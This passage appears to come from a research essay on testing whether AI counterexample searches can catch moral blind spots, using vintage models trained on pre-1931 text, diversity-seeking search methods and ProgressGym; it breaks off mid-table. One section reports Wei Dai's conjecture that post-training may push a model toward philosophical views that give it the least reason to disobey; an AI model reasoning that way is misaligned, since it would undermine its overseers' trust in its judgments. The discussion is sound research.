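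Reasoning can be "human-like" in this sense and still be unconventional. Carlsmith's own example is someone who thinks that eating meat is fine and decides after reflection that it is wrong. His distinction also suggests asking why an objection is missing from a search. A model may be unable to think of it, or may be able to but write something more ordinary because post-training rewarded that. A different prompt might bring the objection out in the second case, but repeated asking wouldn't help in the first.

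Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for years, is much less hopeful. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compares philosophy to the hands that early image generators drew badly. Good philosophy and clear pictures of hands are both rare in training data. Anyone can count fingers, so developers could tell whether image generators were improving, but it is hard to produce more good philosophy or even to recognise progress in it. In the comments, he worries that AIs might seem to improve at philosophy without actually improving, and that people would then trust them.

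Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises a problem with post-training. Dai thinks nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be unsure whether serving human wishes is always right. But developers train AIs to serve those wishes dependably, and Dai suspects this training discourages reasoning that might lead to doubt. An AI might, for example, come to deny that there is any moral truth beyond people's attitudes, because that view gives it the least reason to disobey. A judge with that outlook could be too ready to treat present human preferences as final. One reader replied that developers could use separate systems for philosophical research and for following instructions. That seems a sensible precaution for a search, although Dai offers no measurements to support his conjecture.

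None of the three has shown how well a model would recognise a correct but unpopular objection. Dai's doubts are the most relevant to someone running a search now, because they concern the step where the arguments against confinement are weakest. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he adds that philosophers disagree so widely that much of human philosophy must be wrong. A model that learns to do philosophy as humans do will learn some of those mistakes.

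### What a blind spot would be an error about

Calling something a moral error implies that there is something to be wrong about, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

According to moral realism, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or would think. On this view, slavery in Athens was wrong even if every Athenian, free or enslaved, approved of it on reflection. A blind spot is then a false belief about those facts, or a failure to notice one of them. A whole age can be wrong, and so can all ages together, even if their beliefs are consistent. Confinement is therefore most worrying under realism, because a model could resolve every conflict in its training text and still be wrong, unless some of the intuitions in the text happen to track the moral facts.

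Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever people would accept after reflecting in the right way on what they already value. On this view, a blind spot is a conclusion that people are committed to but haven't yet drawn. That makes consistency checking far more powerful, because the starting points are the age's own values, and a model can find those in the text. Bentham's Bulldog similarly says that AIs should find moral facts easier to discover if they are facts about what we would care about under certain conditions.

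That may be too optimistic, since nobody can run the ideal reflection and compare the result. It is also unclear whose values the reflection should start from. Some constructivists think anyone who reasons at all is committed to respecting other people, so a slave-owner who reflected properly would give up his slaves. Others think reflection leads different people to different conclusions, so a consistent slave-owner might have made no mistake. Carlsmith leaves room for the second possibility. He doubts there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, for example, but thinks we may still care about extending them in *our* way.

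Under relativism, a society's standards determine what is right there. A society can't be wrong about its most basic standards, because there is no further standard for them to match, but it can misapply them or get the facts wrong. A relativist could say that the Quaker slave-owners were wrong by the golden rule, which they accepted, but not that a society that sincerely rejected the golden rule was wrong to keep slaves. For the relativist, a search that stays within the standards of its age misses only what other societies would say by their own standards.

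These differences affect how strongly a principle's survival suggests that it is sound. In the earlier example, the search caught only flaws that conflict with something else people believe. Survival raised the probability that the principle was sound to 0.81, assuming, as a realist might, that half of all blind-spot flaws involve such a conflict. A constructivist who thinks every blind-spot flaw conflicts with something people already value would raise it to 0.93 on the same evidence.

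Researchers can run a search without choosing between these views. Bentham's Bulldog would rather ask AIs what is objectively good than what humans would want on reflection, but expects the two to converge eventually. But anyone who reports 0.93 has assumed that people already hold the values that would expose the flaw, and should state that assumption.

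## Testing for inherited blind spots with models trained on old text

Nobody has a list of the moral errors that people overlook today, but we do have a list of errors that people overlooked in the past. Researchers could train a model only on text from before anyone objected to one of these errors. If the model produces the objection anyway, it did not inherit that blind spot from its training text. If it never does, and no simpler explanation fits, it probably inherited the blind spot.

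A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen cutoff date. Asking a modern model to answer as if the year were 1930 is a poor substitute, because the model has already learned what came later. Further training on old books doesn't reliably remove that knowledge. This limits the evidence that historical models from a project called ProgressGym can provide, because they began as a modern model. A vintage model is trained from scratch, so in principle its moral outlook can come only from text written before its cutoff.

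### talkie and similar models

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law published before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

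They also built a twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on modern web pages, so differences between the two should come from the text. Some of those differences have nothing to do with the date, however. Software had to read the old pages from scans, and its mistakes slow learning. For the same amount of computation, models trained on raw scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On standard tests, talkie does worse than its twin, and about half of the gap remains after removing questions that would make no sense in 1930.

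For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, mostly on books from Harvard's library. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained with several cutoff dates.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
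| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. Neither that model nor any other vintage model larger than talkie seems to have appeared by early October. The team estimates that enough old English text survives to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models anyone would now use for a counterexample search.

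### How later ideas get in

Leakage is knowledge from after the cutoff that reaches a vintage model through its data, its later training or its judge. It can ruin the test because a leaked objection looks exactly like one the model worked out itself.

Asked who was president in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms, but old books often contain later introductions and footnotes, and catalogue dates can be wrong. One of TypewriterLM's answers drew on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a much later volume that passed the 1913 cutoff because the library had dated it by the first year of its series.

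Removing later text from the training collection helps, but it is hard to know whether any remains. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, built a vintage model of classical Chinese and at first dated books by the first dynasty mentioned in their opening lines. This rule let in the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as a text from the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and still found at least four late books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu's tests on the finished model revealed none of this, so a model can seem free of later knowledge even when its training text includes later writing.

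Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. After post-training, talkie showed knowledge of 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. When the researchers also required the correct year, the figures were 34.5% and zero. The 0.9% figure may understate the leakage, because talkie also missed about half of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same 53% rate, about 1.7% of later events have leaked. The true share could be higher because leaked events probably appear less often in its training text than earlier events do.

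Later moral ideas are harder to filter out of training text than later events. A filter can look for "United Nations", but a sentence saying that wives should control their own money could come from 1880 or 1980. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have picked up social values from after 1913 without anyone noticing. Translations can easily introduce such values. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained Polish models on text up to 1918 and later found 79 translations in the collection that were recent enough to be in copyright, which the library had filed under the period of the original work.

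Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues first post-trained talkie on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, which carried little risk of this. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that using Claude inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to the period. After this process, a smaller version of talkie answered in lists, like a web article. Although Claude was not grading moral views, it could still have favoured answers with a modern moral tone.

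For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed an answer into the post-training data only if its words came from a passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them. Restricting the answers' wording is a much stricter precaution, although modern models still helped choose the examples.

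Researchers could avoid the problem by skipping post-training, but base models are bad at answering questions. Talkie gave the correct year and some correct detail for 2.9% of the events before its cutoff when tested before post-training, and for 34.5% after it. The model presumably had most of the knowledge already but didn't produce it when asked. A base model might fail to produce a moral objection for the same reason.

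### What is known of their moral outlook

Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its training texts and can give offensive answers. Kocur's models reproduce prejudices of their period, including antisemitism.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. The researchers took twelve moral questions from old opinion surveys, removed the moral vocabulary and had talkie complete the sentences with a verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job even though her husband can support her. In talkie's completions, spanking a naughty child was justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences are hostile to harmony. On ten of the twelve questions, talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts.

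That number overstates how much the two models would disagree about morality in general. All twelve topics were contested, and the researchers picked some from the questions on which public opinion has changed most. Both models would presumably give the same verdict on a principle such as "people should return what they borrow."

Eight of the twelve questions came from Gallup polls. Talkie's verdict was on the same side as the majority in the oldest available poll for five of them. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion of its day. Gallup also began polling only in 1935 and asked some of these questions as late as the 1960s, so a mismatch may mean only that people had changed their minds by then. Yakura and colleagues also point out that surviving text over-represents people who could write and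 publish.

In the main part of the study, 240 people talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its verdicts. Before and after, they rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked with GPT-5.5. The trial measured how people today see the past. Nobody asked talkie for objections to a principle, so the trial gives no evidence about whether it could find any.

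Participants in the conversations pointed out that talkie's answers supported equality in the abstract, but its verdicts about particular groups conflicted with that principle. A consistency check could expose such conflicts, so the model apparently has at least some of the premises for objections that later became common.

### How to run the direct test

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published the results of asking a vintage model for counterexamples to a principle that people later rejected, though a brief search could easily have missed them. The necessary models exist, so someone could run the test now.

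The researchers first need a principle that most people accepted before the cutoff and most people reject today. People of the time should have been able to understand the objection to it without new facts. Slavery is a poor choice, since abolitionists had published many objections to it long before 1913. A better choice for talkie might be the principle that a public library treats everyone fairly if anyone may enter for free on the same terms. The later objection is that a library at the top of a flight of steps satisfies this principle but shuts out people in wheelchairs. Everyone in 1930 knew that some people couldn't climb steps, but probably few thought the library was treating them unfairly.

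The researchers next need to find out when people first made the objection in writing. The first American standard for making buildings accessible to disabled people dates from 1961, and campaigners made the moral argument widely known over the next two decades. But a reader on crutches may have written to a newspaper about it in 1905. The researchers should search the old text for terms used at the time, such as "cripple" and "invalid chair", because a search for "wheelchair access" would find nothing. People who couldn't climb the steps into libraries presumably knew that the steps kept them out, so the blind spot may have been limited to people who wrote and published.

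If the first written objection to a principle appeared after the model's training cutoff, researchers can use the model as it is. If it appeared before, they can train a new model with an earlier cutoff or without the passages that contain the objection, but this is expensive. Leaving the passages in and counting them is much cheaper. Three letters to newspapers among 260 billion tokens would hardly explain why a model found the objection, but three thousand might. Researchers could repeat the test on many principles to see whether the model finds only objections that are already common in its training text.

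They then ask the model for counterexamples many times, without giving the answer away. A prompt that mentions buildings or bodies would supply half of the library objection. The safest approach would be to have someone who doesn't know the target objection write the prompts and mix the principle in with others. With a base model, the wording also takes trial and error. Yakura and colleagues found that when they continued a sentence with "because", talkie repeated its verdict as the reason. Starting a new sentence with "The reason is that" solved the problem. For counterexamples, the prompt could present a few worked examples from before the cutoff, such as Socrates and the borrowed weapon, then state the new principle and let the model continue.

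The vintage model also judges its own cases. Whatever it proposes, the researchers should separately ask it to judge the later objection, written in the language of the period: a man who cannot walk comes to the library, finds twenty steps and goes home. Otherwise, if the model failed to propose this objection, the researchers would not learn how it would have judged it.

Human scorers then check the proposed cases for the later objection. They need to agree beforehand on what counts. The cases might well include a man in rags whom the librarian would turn away, or labourers who are at work whenever the library is open. Both are reasonable objections, but critics in 1930 could have made them, so neither reveals the blind spot. A lame man who can't get up the steps would count, even if the answer never uses the word "disabled". A modern model would be a risky scorer because it might read the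 modern objection into a vague answer. Ideally the scorers wouldn't know which model wrote each answer, though the old-fashioned prose will often make it obvious.

The modern twin should get the same prompts. Its training text presumably contains the objection, so its results show how often a model of this size produces the objection when it could have learned it. GPT-5.5 would be a worse comparison because it is far more capable and has had much more post-training. In Yakura and colleagues' first attempts, 94 of GPT-5.5's 300 answers didn't take a side. The published twin is a base model, so researchers should compare it with the base version of talkie or give both models the same post-training.

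Both models should also be given a control task unrelated to morality. Drucker and Mahowald's definition of a game as an activity done for fun would work, because unhappy professional gamblers are a counterexample and they existed in 1930 too. A second control could be a moral principle with a flaw that critics saw at the time. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise people it classed as feeble-minded without their consent, but G. K. Chesterton had attacked eugenics in a book five years earlier. If talkie can't find an objection to compulsory sterilisation, its failure to mention the library steps is very little evidence of a blind spot inherited from its training text.

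Finally, the researchers should probe for leakage of this particular objection. Asking who was president in 1936 isn't enough. They can search the training text for later phrases, such as "barrier-free", and measure how improbable these phrases are to the model. The usual measure is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

More bits per byte means that a model predicts the text less well. For Kocur's largest model, words from after 1918 took about 3.1 bits per byte more than words from the period, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. If talkie predicts the language of disability campaigners at least as well as its twin does, some of that language has probably leaked into talkie's training text.

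### What each outcome would show

| Outcome | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed and accepted | The search can get past this blind spot despite its training text | Leakage, early dissent that the researchers missed, or a hint in the prompt |
| Proposed and dismissed | The generator can reach the objection, but the judge shares the outlook of the age | The judge misunderstood the case, or rejects most cases |
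| Never proposed | The generator may have inherited the blind spot | The model is too weak, the prompt is poor, or there were too few attempts |

If the model proposes the case and then dismisses it, the researchers should look at the reason. The reason might be that the porter would gladly carry the man up the steps, which is a hopeful assumption about porters. Or it might be that a library can't be expected to suit invalids, which accepts what the principle implies. Better information could change the first reason but not the second. Such a dismissal would also be the best evidence that the judge is a bigger obstacle than the generator.

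A finding that a model never proposed the objection means little without the number of attempts. If the objection doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, the researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about three in a thousand. A search of 10,000 attempts could therefore still produce about 30 examples of it.

The separate question to the judge is useful when the generator fails. If talkie's cases never include the steps, but it judges that the man has a complaint when given a description of him, the search needs a better source of cases. If it judges that he has no complaint, a better source wouldn't be enough.

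### Why a small model's failure is ambiguous

Suppose talkie produces the library objection in none of 1,000 attempts, and its twin produces it in three. The objection probably appeared many times in the twin's training text, yet the twin almost never produced it. In that case, a model of this size is too weak for the test, and talkie's failure isn't evidence that it inherited a blind spot.

Suppose the twin produces the objection 300 times and talkie never does, while the two do about equally well on the definition of a game and on compulsory sterilisation. The old text would then be the most likely cause of the difference. But this would show only that models of talkie's size need the objection to be in their training text. A more capable model trained on the same text might reason from the idea of fairness to the library steps.

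Some evidence suggests that talkie can't yet get far beyond its text on any subject. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to write computer programs from a few examples in the prompt. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best one, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places into one that decodes it. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, although they improved slowly as they got larger.

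Researchers could repeat the moral test on vintage models of several sizes. If larger models find more of the visible flaws but still none of the blind-spot flaws, inheritance becomes the better explanation. If they get better at both, the smaller models were probably too weak. The shortage of old text makes this difficult, particularly for early cutoffs. A cutoff of 1800 would let researchers test many more past errors, but it would leave much less text to train on.

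### From past blind spots to ours

Suppose researchers test a vintage model on 20 past errors, and it both proposes and accepts the later objection to two of them. The estimated probability that the search catches a blind-spot flaw, d, is then 0.1, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.32. This estimate would be rough, but better than a guess. In the earlier example, surviving such a search would raise the probability that the principle is sound from 0.71 to 0.74, or to 0.79 if d were 0.32.

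It might still be too high for our own blind spots. The researchers' list leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, which may well be harder to find. The researchers also chose the principle about libraries because they already had the steps in mind, whereas nobody knows which of today's principles to test or how to word them. Finally, their scorers already agreed with the right objection, but scorers of a search today might not.

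The estimate could also be too low, because today's leading models are far more capable than talkie and have learned from more varied text, including much written by people whom publishers in 1930 ignored.

A model's success may depend largely on how close people were to finding the objection themselves. A model with a cutoff of 1930 might find an objection first written down in 1935, because the arguments leading to it were already in print, and miss one from 1990. Researchers could use Ranke-4B's series of cutoffs to measure how quickly the success rate falls as the gap between cutoff and objection grows. But they couldn't tell which of those success rates applies to our own errors, because we don't know whether someone will first object to them in five years or in two hundred.

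## Ways to widen the cases a search proposes

Asking a model for more objections mostly produces more of the cases that people already write about. A more specific prompt can help, as in the small trial that asked models for taboos, but whoever writes it has to know what to ask for. To get less familiar cases, researchers can also specify combinations of features the model must cover, give it critics from other times, reward it for producing something different, or try to predict how moral opinion will change.

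The evidence so far mostly concerns whether these techniques produce varied and usable cases, which is easier. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of them catches blind-spot flaws. A vintage model would allow a fairly direct comparison. Researchers could run talkie on the library principle with and without one of these designs and count how often the steps turn up.

### Asking about every combination

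Systematic variation means listing the features a case can have and asking for a case with each combination of them. Combinations that few people have written about then get as many attempts as familiar ones.

Psychologists have long built moral dilemmas this way by hand. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 do most of the writing. They began with a causal diagram that could vary in three ways. The harm is either a means to some good or a side effect of it, and it either depends on what the main character does or would happen anyway. The character either causes the harm or fails to stop someone else from causing it. GPT-4 filled in a template with a person, an action, a good, a harm and other possible causes, and the researchers joined the pieces into stories. With eight versions of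 each scenario, fifty scenarios gave them 400 stories, which they named OffTheRails.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but the residents who love it won't be able to use it for a while. In another version, the city has ordered construction there, so the residents will lose the use of the park whatever Noor does. In a third, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't prevent it.

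A hundred people rated 80 of the stories. As the researchers expected, participants found harm less acceptable when it was avoidable and when it was a means to the good outcome, though both effects were small. The researchers also expected participants to judge causing harm more harshly than failing to prevent it, which is the usual finding. They report no clear effect, and their estimate for permissibility is slightly in the opposite direction. They suggest that people may judge letting a colleague go ahead differently from letting a runaway trolley roll on, and that readers may have assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

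OffTheRails was built to compare judges, but one difficulty in building it also applies to a search for objections. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of a story at once, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage. Newer models presumably do better, but someone should still check a sample of the stories, because a case labeled as one combination may really belong to another.

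The repaired principle from the supermarket example says that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without consent, for the convenience of others, by taking or damaging something to which that person has a right. A grid for testing it might look like this:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | A healthy adult, a young child, an adult with dementia, an animal, someone not yet born, someone who has died |
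| What the harm is | Pain or injury, confinement, loss of a home or possessions, humiliation |
| Relation to those who benefit | In their care, a neighbour, a stranger |
| How it comes about | Someone does it, someone fails to prevent it |

There are 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. A search with 10,000 attempts could make about 69 for each combination, whereas an unprompted search would probably use most of its attempts on healthy adults living near airports and factories.

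One cell combines a young child, pain, a stranger and an act. A shopkeeper who is tired of teenagers hanging about installs a device that emits a tone too high for most adults to hear. Babies in prams hear it too, and their parents can't tell why they are crying. Whether the principle forbids this depends on whether a baby has a right to quiet on someone else's premises, and many people would say a shopkeeper may make whatever noise he likes.

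Another cell combines an adult with dementia, humiliation, being in someone's care, and a failure to prevent. A man who always dressed carefully now lives in a care home. To save time, the staff leave spilled lunch on his shirt all afternoon, and his old colleagues see him like that when they visit. Nobody has taken or damaged anything of his. If the principle is meant as a full account of this kind of wrong, it permits what the staff do, and anyone who thinks they wrong him has found a counterexample. A judge might reply that he no longer minds, so there is no harm.

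An unprompted search could easily skip both cases, though neither is a blind spot, since most people can see the problem once they hear it. The second case also belongs to a large group, the 72 cells where someone merely fails to prevent a harm. The principle is about taking and damaging, so on the full-account reading it may well permit everything in those cells. Whoever runs the search can ask whether that is right before generating any stories.

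It would be a mistake to delete cells too quickly because they look senseless, such as confining someone who has died. Museums keep skeletons in glass cases, and some of those people had asked for a burial. A cell may seem senseless only because people now don't think of anyone as having a complaint there.

The grid guarantees that the search tries each combination, but a model will still tend to write the most obvious story within each cell. Sixty-nine attempts at "an animal, confinement, in their care" will probably produce many stories about bored dogs.

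*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) suggests two easy additions. It presents each scenario in five wordings that leave everything morally relevant unchanged, and at five levels of seriousness. One scenario about a chemical spill ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. If a judge's verdict changes with the wording, the verdict is partly noise. If the verdict never gets harsher as the harm grows, the judge may not be responding to the harm. Using five wordings for each cell would produce 720 stories, which is still a small search.

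The main weakness is that people today choose which features to vary. *CORDA* (2026) uses 90 dilemmas in six categories, including trolleys, transplants, animals, and a laboratory evacuation with a choice between saving a human and saving a robot. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies features such as species, race, profession and age one at a time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* draws on Philippa Foot, Judith Jarvis Thomson, Peter Singer and Lawrence Kohlberg, whose examples most ethics students meet early, and varies features including nationality, religion and criminal history. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but most of the features are ones over which people already accuse each other of prejudice.

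A careful designer in 1930 could have tested the library principle with every combination of sex, race, religion and class, but none of those features would have led anyone to consider the steps.

It helps to take the features from the words of the principle and ask what could vary for each word. The grid above fails even this test, because it varies who is harmed, how badly and by whom, but not whether the person harmed consented.

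### Critics from other centuries and languages

Medieval opponents of lending at interest would probably have noticed the omission. Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that a borrower who pays interest does so under a kind of necessity and therefore not entirely willingly. His remark suggests a case in which a man borrows at a ruinous rate to pay for his daughter's operation, signs without hesitation, and later loses his house. He consented, so the principle doesn't condemn the lender. A modern generator might produce this case unaided, because people who campaign against payday loans say something similar today, but the 144-case grid could not have produced it.

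Researchers could collect texts that attack practices accepted in their day, from as many periods and languages as possible. For each principle, a program would select the passages closest to it in meaning, using the same kind of embeddings that Jiang and colleagues used to compare answers. The generator would then read a passage and write a case in which the same complaint applies to the principle. This addresses objections that a model has learned but hardly ever produces, because a passage's rarity in the training text matters much less once the passage is in the prompt.

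However, the program may not find the right passage. Abu al-Ala al-Ma'arri, an eleventh-century Syrian poet, objected to taking honey because the bees had not gathered it for anyone else. His objection, like the principle, is about taking something from those with a right to it. But a program looking for text about rights, harm and convenience is more likely to return an essay on property law. Drawing some passages at random would avoid this, but it would also mean reading many that have nothing to do with the principle.

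There seems to be no published test of whether retrieved dissent improves a counterexample search.

A vintage model such as talkie has one advantage over an archive, which is that it can respond to a principle nobody had stated before 1931. The nearest evidence that this might be useful comes from Yakura and colleagues, whose participants also rated how far their conversation had given them new perspectives. Those who talked with talkie averaged 4.15 on a seven-point scale, against 3.43 for those who talked with GPT-5.5. About half of the difference came from a question on whether the conversation had changed how they saw the past and the present, which is unsurprising after talking with a model trained on text from before 1931. People can also find a conversation eye-opening without hearing any good objections.

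In the same experiment, talking with talkie lowered people's opinion of the morals of the past, so a judge who knows that an objection comes from 1930 may view it less favorably for that reason. Restating the objection in modern English without the date would be safer, as long as someone checks that the restatement hasn't turned it into a modern complaint that is easier to accept.

Most objections from such critics will be wrong, and many will be unpleasant. Given its answer about interracial marriage, talkie would presumably produce an objection to the principle that adults may marry whom they like. We have good reason to reject that objection, because it rests on false beliefs about race. Deciding which unfamiliar objections deserve serious consideration is a separate and difficult task.

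An easier way to use old dissent is to add the feature it raises to the grid without accepting its verdict. One can add insects without agreeing with al-Ma'arri about honey, and add "consented out of desperate need" without sharing Aquinas's view of interest. Insects would be a seventh kind of victim, which brings the grid to 168 cases, and two values for consent would double it to 336. Even a bad objection can supply a useful feature. A critic who thinks a married woman's job harms her children is probably wrong about the job, but a grid that omits children whose carers are busy elsewhere is incomplete.

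If this works, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with four values each would give over a million. Software testers face the same problem and often settle for a smaller set in which every pair of values appears together at least once. In the original 144-case grid, 24 well-chosen cases would cover every pair. Such a set can miss an objection that depends on three features at once, as perhaps the one about the man in the care home does.

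### Rewarding cases for being different

A grid covers only the differences that someone thought to list. Another approach is to reward the generator for any case unlike those it has already produced.

Novelty search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes many attempts at a problem, keeps the better ones, and randomly alters them to make new ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze can get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit, because every way out first leads further away. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards the robot for ending up somewhere it hasn't been. Lehman and Stanley found that this did significantly better than aiming at the goal, both in the maze and in a task where a simulated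 robot learned to walk.

The usual measure of novelty is the average distance from a new attempt to the k earlier ones that most resemble it:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, each of its k nearest earlier attempts)

Rewarding a counterexample search for the judge's approval, the obvious goal, could lead it to a dead end. A panel like the one at Valladolid would have given low marks to an objection to slavery as such, and even lower marks to a clumsy first attempt at one. A generator that kept only its most persuasive cases would discard that attempt before it could be improved. Rewarding novelty would keep it in the search because it is unusual.

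Novelty search rewards a case for being different, even if the case is pointless. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that it works poorly when there are very many ways to be different, and moral cases can differ in almost any way. Their own method, MAP-Elites, also considers quality. A person chooses a measure of quality and a few features, then divides each feature into bands to make a map of cells. The program creates some random solutions, assigns each to its cell, and keeps only the best in every cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the solution there, and measures the result. If the new solution's cell is empty or holds a worse one, the program puts the new solution there.

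For robots, the map might hold the fastest design for each combination of height and weight, so a tall, heavy robot never competes with a small, quick one. Mouret and Clune report that changing the solution in one cell often produces a good solution for another, and that this can work better than searching for each cell separately. Their paper was a preliminary draft with early data, but the method has been widely used since. In a moral search, a model might change the story about the shopkeeper's device so that dogs hear the high tone too. The new story would belong in a different cell, where the generator might otherwise have put a less interesting one.

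Mouret and Clune also say that their method is unnecessary when one can move directly from cell to cell, because one can then try them all. The 144-case grid mostly doesn't need MAP-Elites, since anyone can ask a language model for a case about a baby, a stranger and pain. The method is more useful for features that a prompt can't reliably set, such as how much judges disagree about a case, or how far the verdict depends on a disputed fact. A map with disagreement as one of its features would keep cases that split the judges, even when most judges vote to dismiss them.

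*DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites, which keeps the best item in each cell of a map, to evolve hard but solvable questions for training a language model. It uses problems whose answers a program can verify, so the best question in a cell is best by a fairly solid standard. A moral search has no such standard, so the "best" case is usually the one the judge prefers. Suppose a map made in a slave-owning society has a cell for "harm to a member of the household". A story about an ill-treated nephew will replace any story about a slave. Keeping several cases in each cell, including one picked at random, would reduce this risk.

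A growing collection of cases can also seem broader than it is. The system in *QD-Rec* (2026) searches for varied recommendations, and a language model decides whether each new one differs enough from its nearest neighbours to join the archive. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but its diversity, measured by the average distance between entries, changed little after about the first hundred evaluations. The new entries probably differed from each other but fell within the range that earlier ones already covered. A counterexample search could likewise produce a thousand different cases within a narrow range.

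The average distance between cases is a rather blunt measure, though. Among 101 cases, one that resembles none of the others appears in only 100 of the 5,050 pairs, so it barely changes the average. A search that found one extraordinary objection would look as stagnant as a search that found none, even though it needs only one.

A deeper problem is that the measure of difference also comes from text. An embedding model places two cases close together if its training text tends to discuss them in similar terms. A model trained on the papers of eighteenth-century planters might place the whipping of a slave close to the beating of an ox, as two kinds of damage to an owner's property. Once the archive contained the beating of the ox, the search would earn almost no novelty reward for proposing the whipping of the slave. An embedding model might also rate a noisy airport in Peru as quite different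 from a noisy airport in Spain. Researchers could use two embedding models trained on text from different periods and keep any case that either one rates as new. This would help only where the two periods have different blind spots.

### Projecting moral change forward

People in many countries have come to condemn slavery, judicial torture and the legal subjection of wives. If these changes follow a pattern, a program might learn the pattern from old text and predict what people will condemn next. The generator could then use those predictions as starting points for new cases.

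Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tools for this kind of research. They worried about lock-in, meaning that AI systems trained on present preferences might entrench present errors by passing them back to their users. They wanted systems that could learn how moral progress happens, and cite Williams's paper on moral catastrophe among the reasons.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, nearly all of it in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two sizes of the Llama 3 model further on that century's text. The 18 models stand in for the people of those nine centuries. To compare values, the researchers asked a model 5,104 questions and condensed its answers into 19 numbers, reflecting traits such as willingness to deceive and the weight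 given to loyalty. They then scored how similar two sets of numbers were, with 1 as a perfect match.

The tools pose three challenges, each of which moves through the centuries in order:

- In Follow, an AI system sees each century's preferences and has to match them.
- In Predict, the system sees the same preferences but scores more for resembling later centuries.
- In Coevolve, the influence runs both ways. The stand-in for humanity also learns from the AI system's answers, and the score depends on whether its values still keep up with the actual course of history.

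Qiu and colleagues tried two simple approaches. The "lifelong" one retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive, without any attempt at prediction. The "extrapolative" one projects the preferences forward and trains on the projection. The simplest projection draws a straight line through the last two centuries:

next century = 2 × latest − previous

Each preference is recorded as +1 or −1, depending on which of two answers people favour. If they favoured the first answer in both centuries, the straight-line projection is 2 − 1 = 1, so nothing changes. If they switched from the second answer to the first, it is 2 − (−1) = 3, which is still the first answer but with more weight. The projection can therefore strengthen a recent change of mind but can't predict a new one.

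The other version projects two centuries ahead by fitting a curve through the last three centuries. Under the formula in the paper's theorem, the projection is 6 × latest − 8 × previous + 3 × the one before. Suppose people accepted slavery in the eighteenth century (−1) and condemned it in the nineteenth and twentieth (+1). Because opinion changed and then stayed the same, the curve bends back down, and the projection for the twenty-second century is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong preference for slavery.

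The table gives scores for the smaller models. In all three rows, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, a kind of post-training that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward score. They built each century's system on the previous century's.

| Method | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
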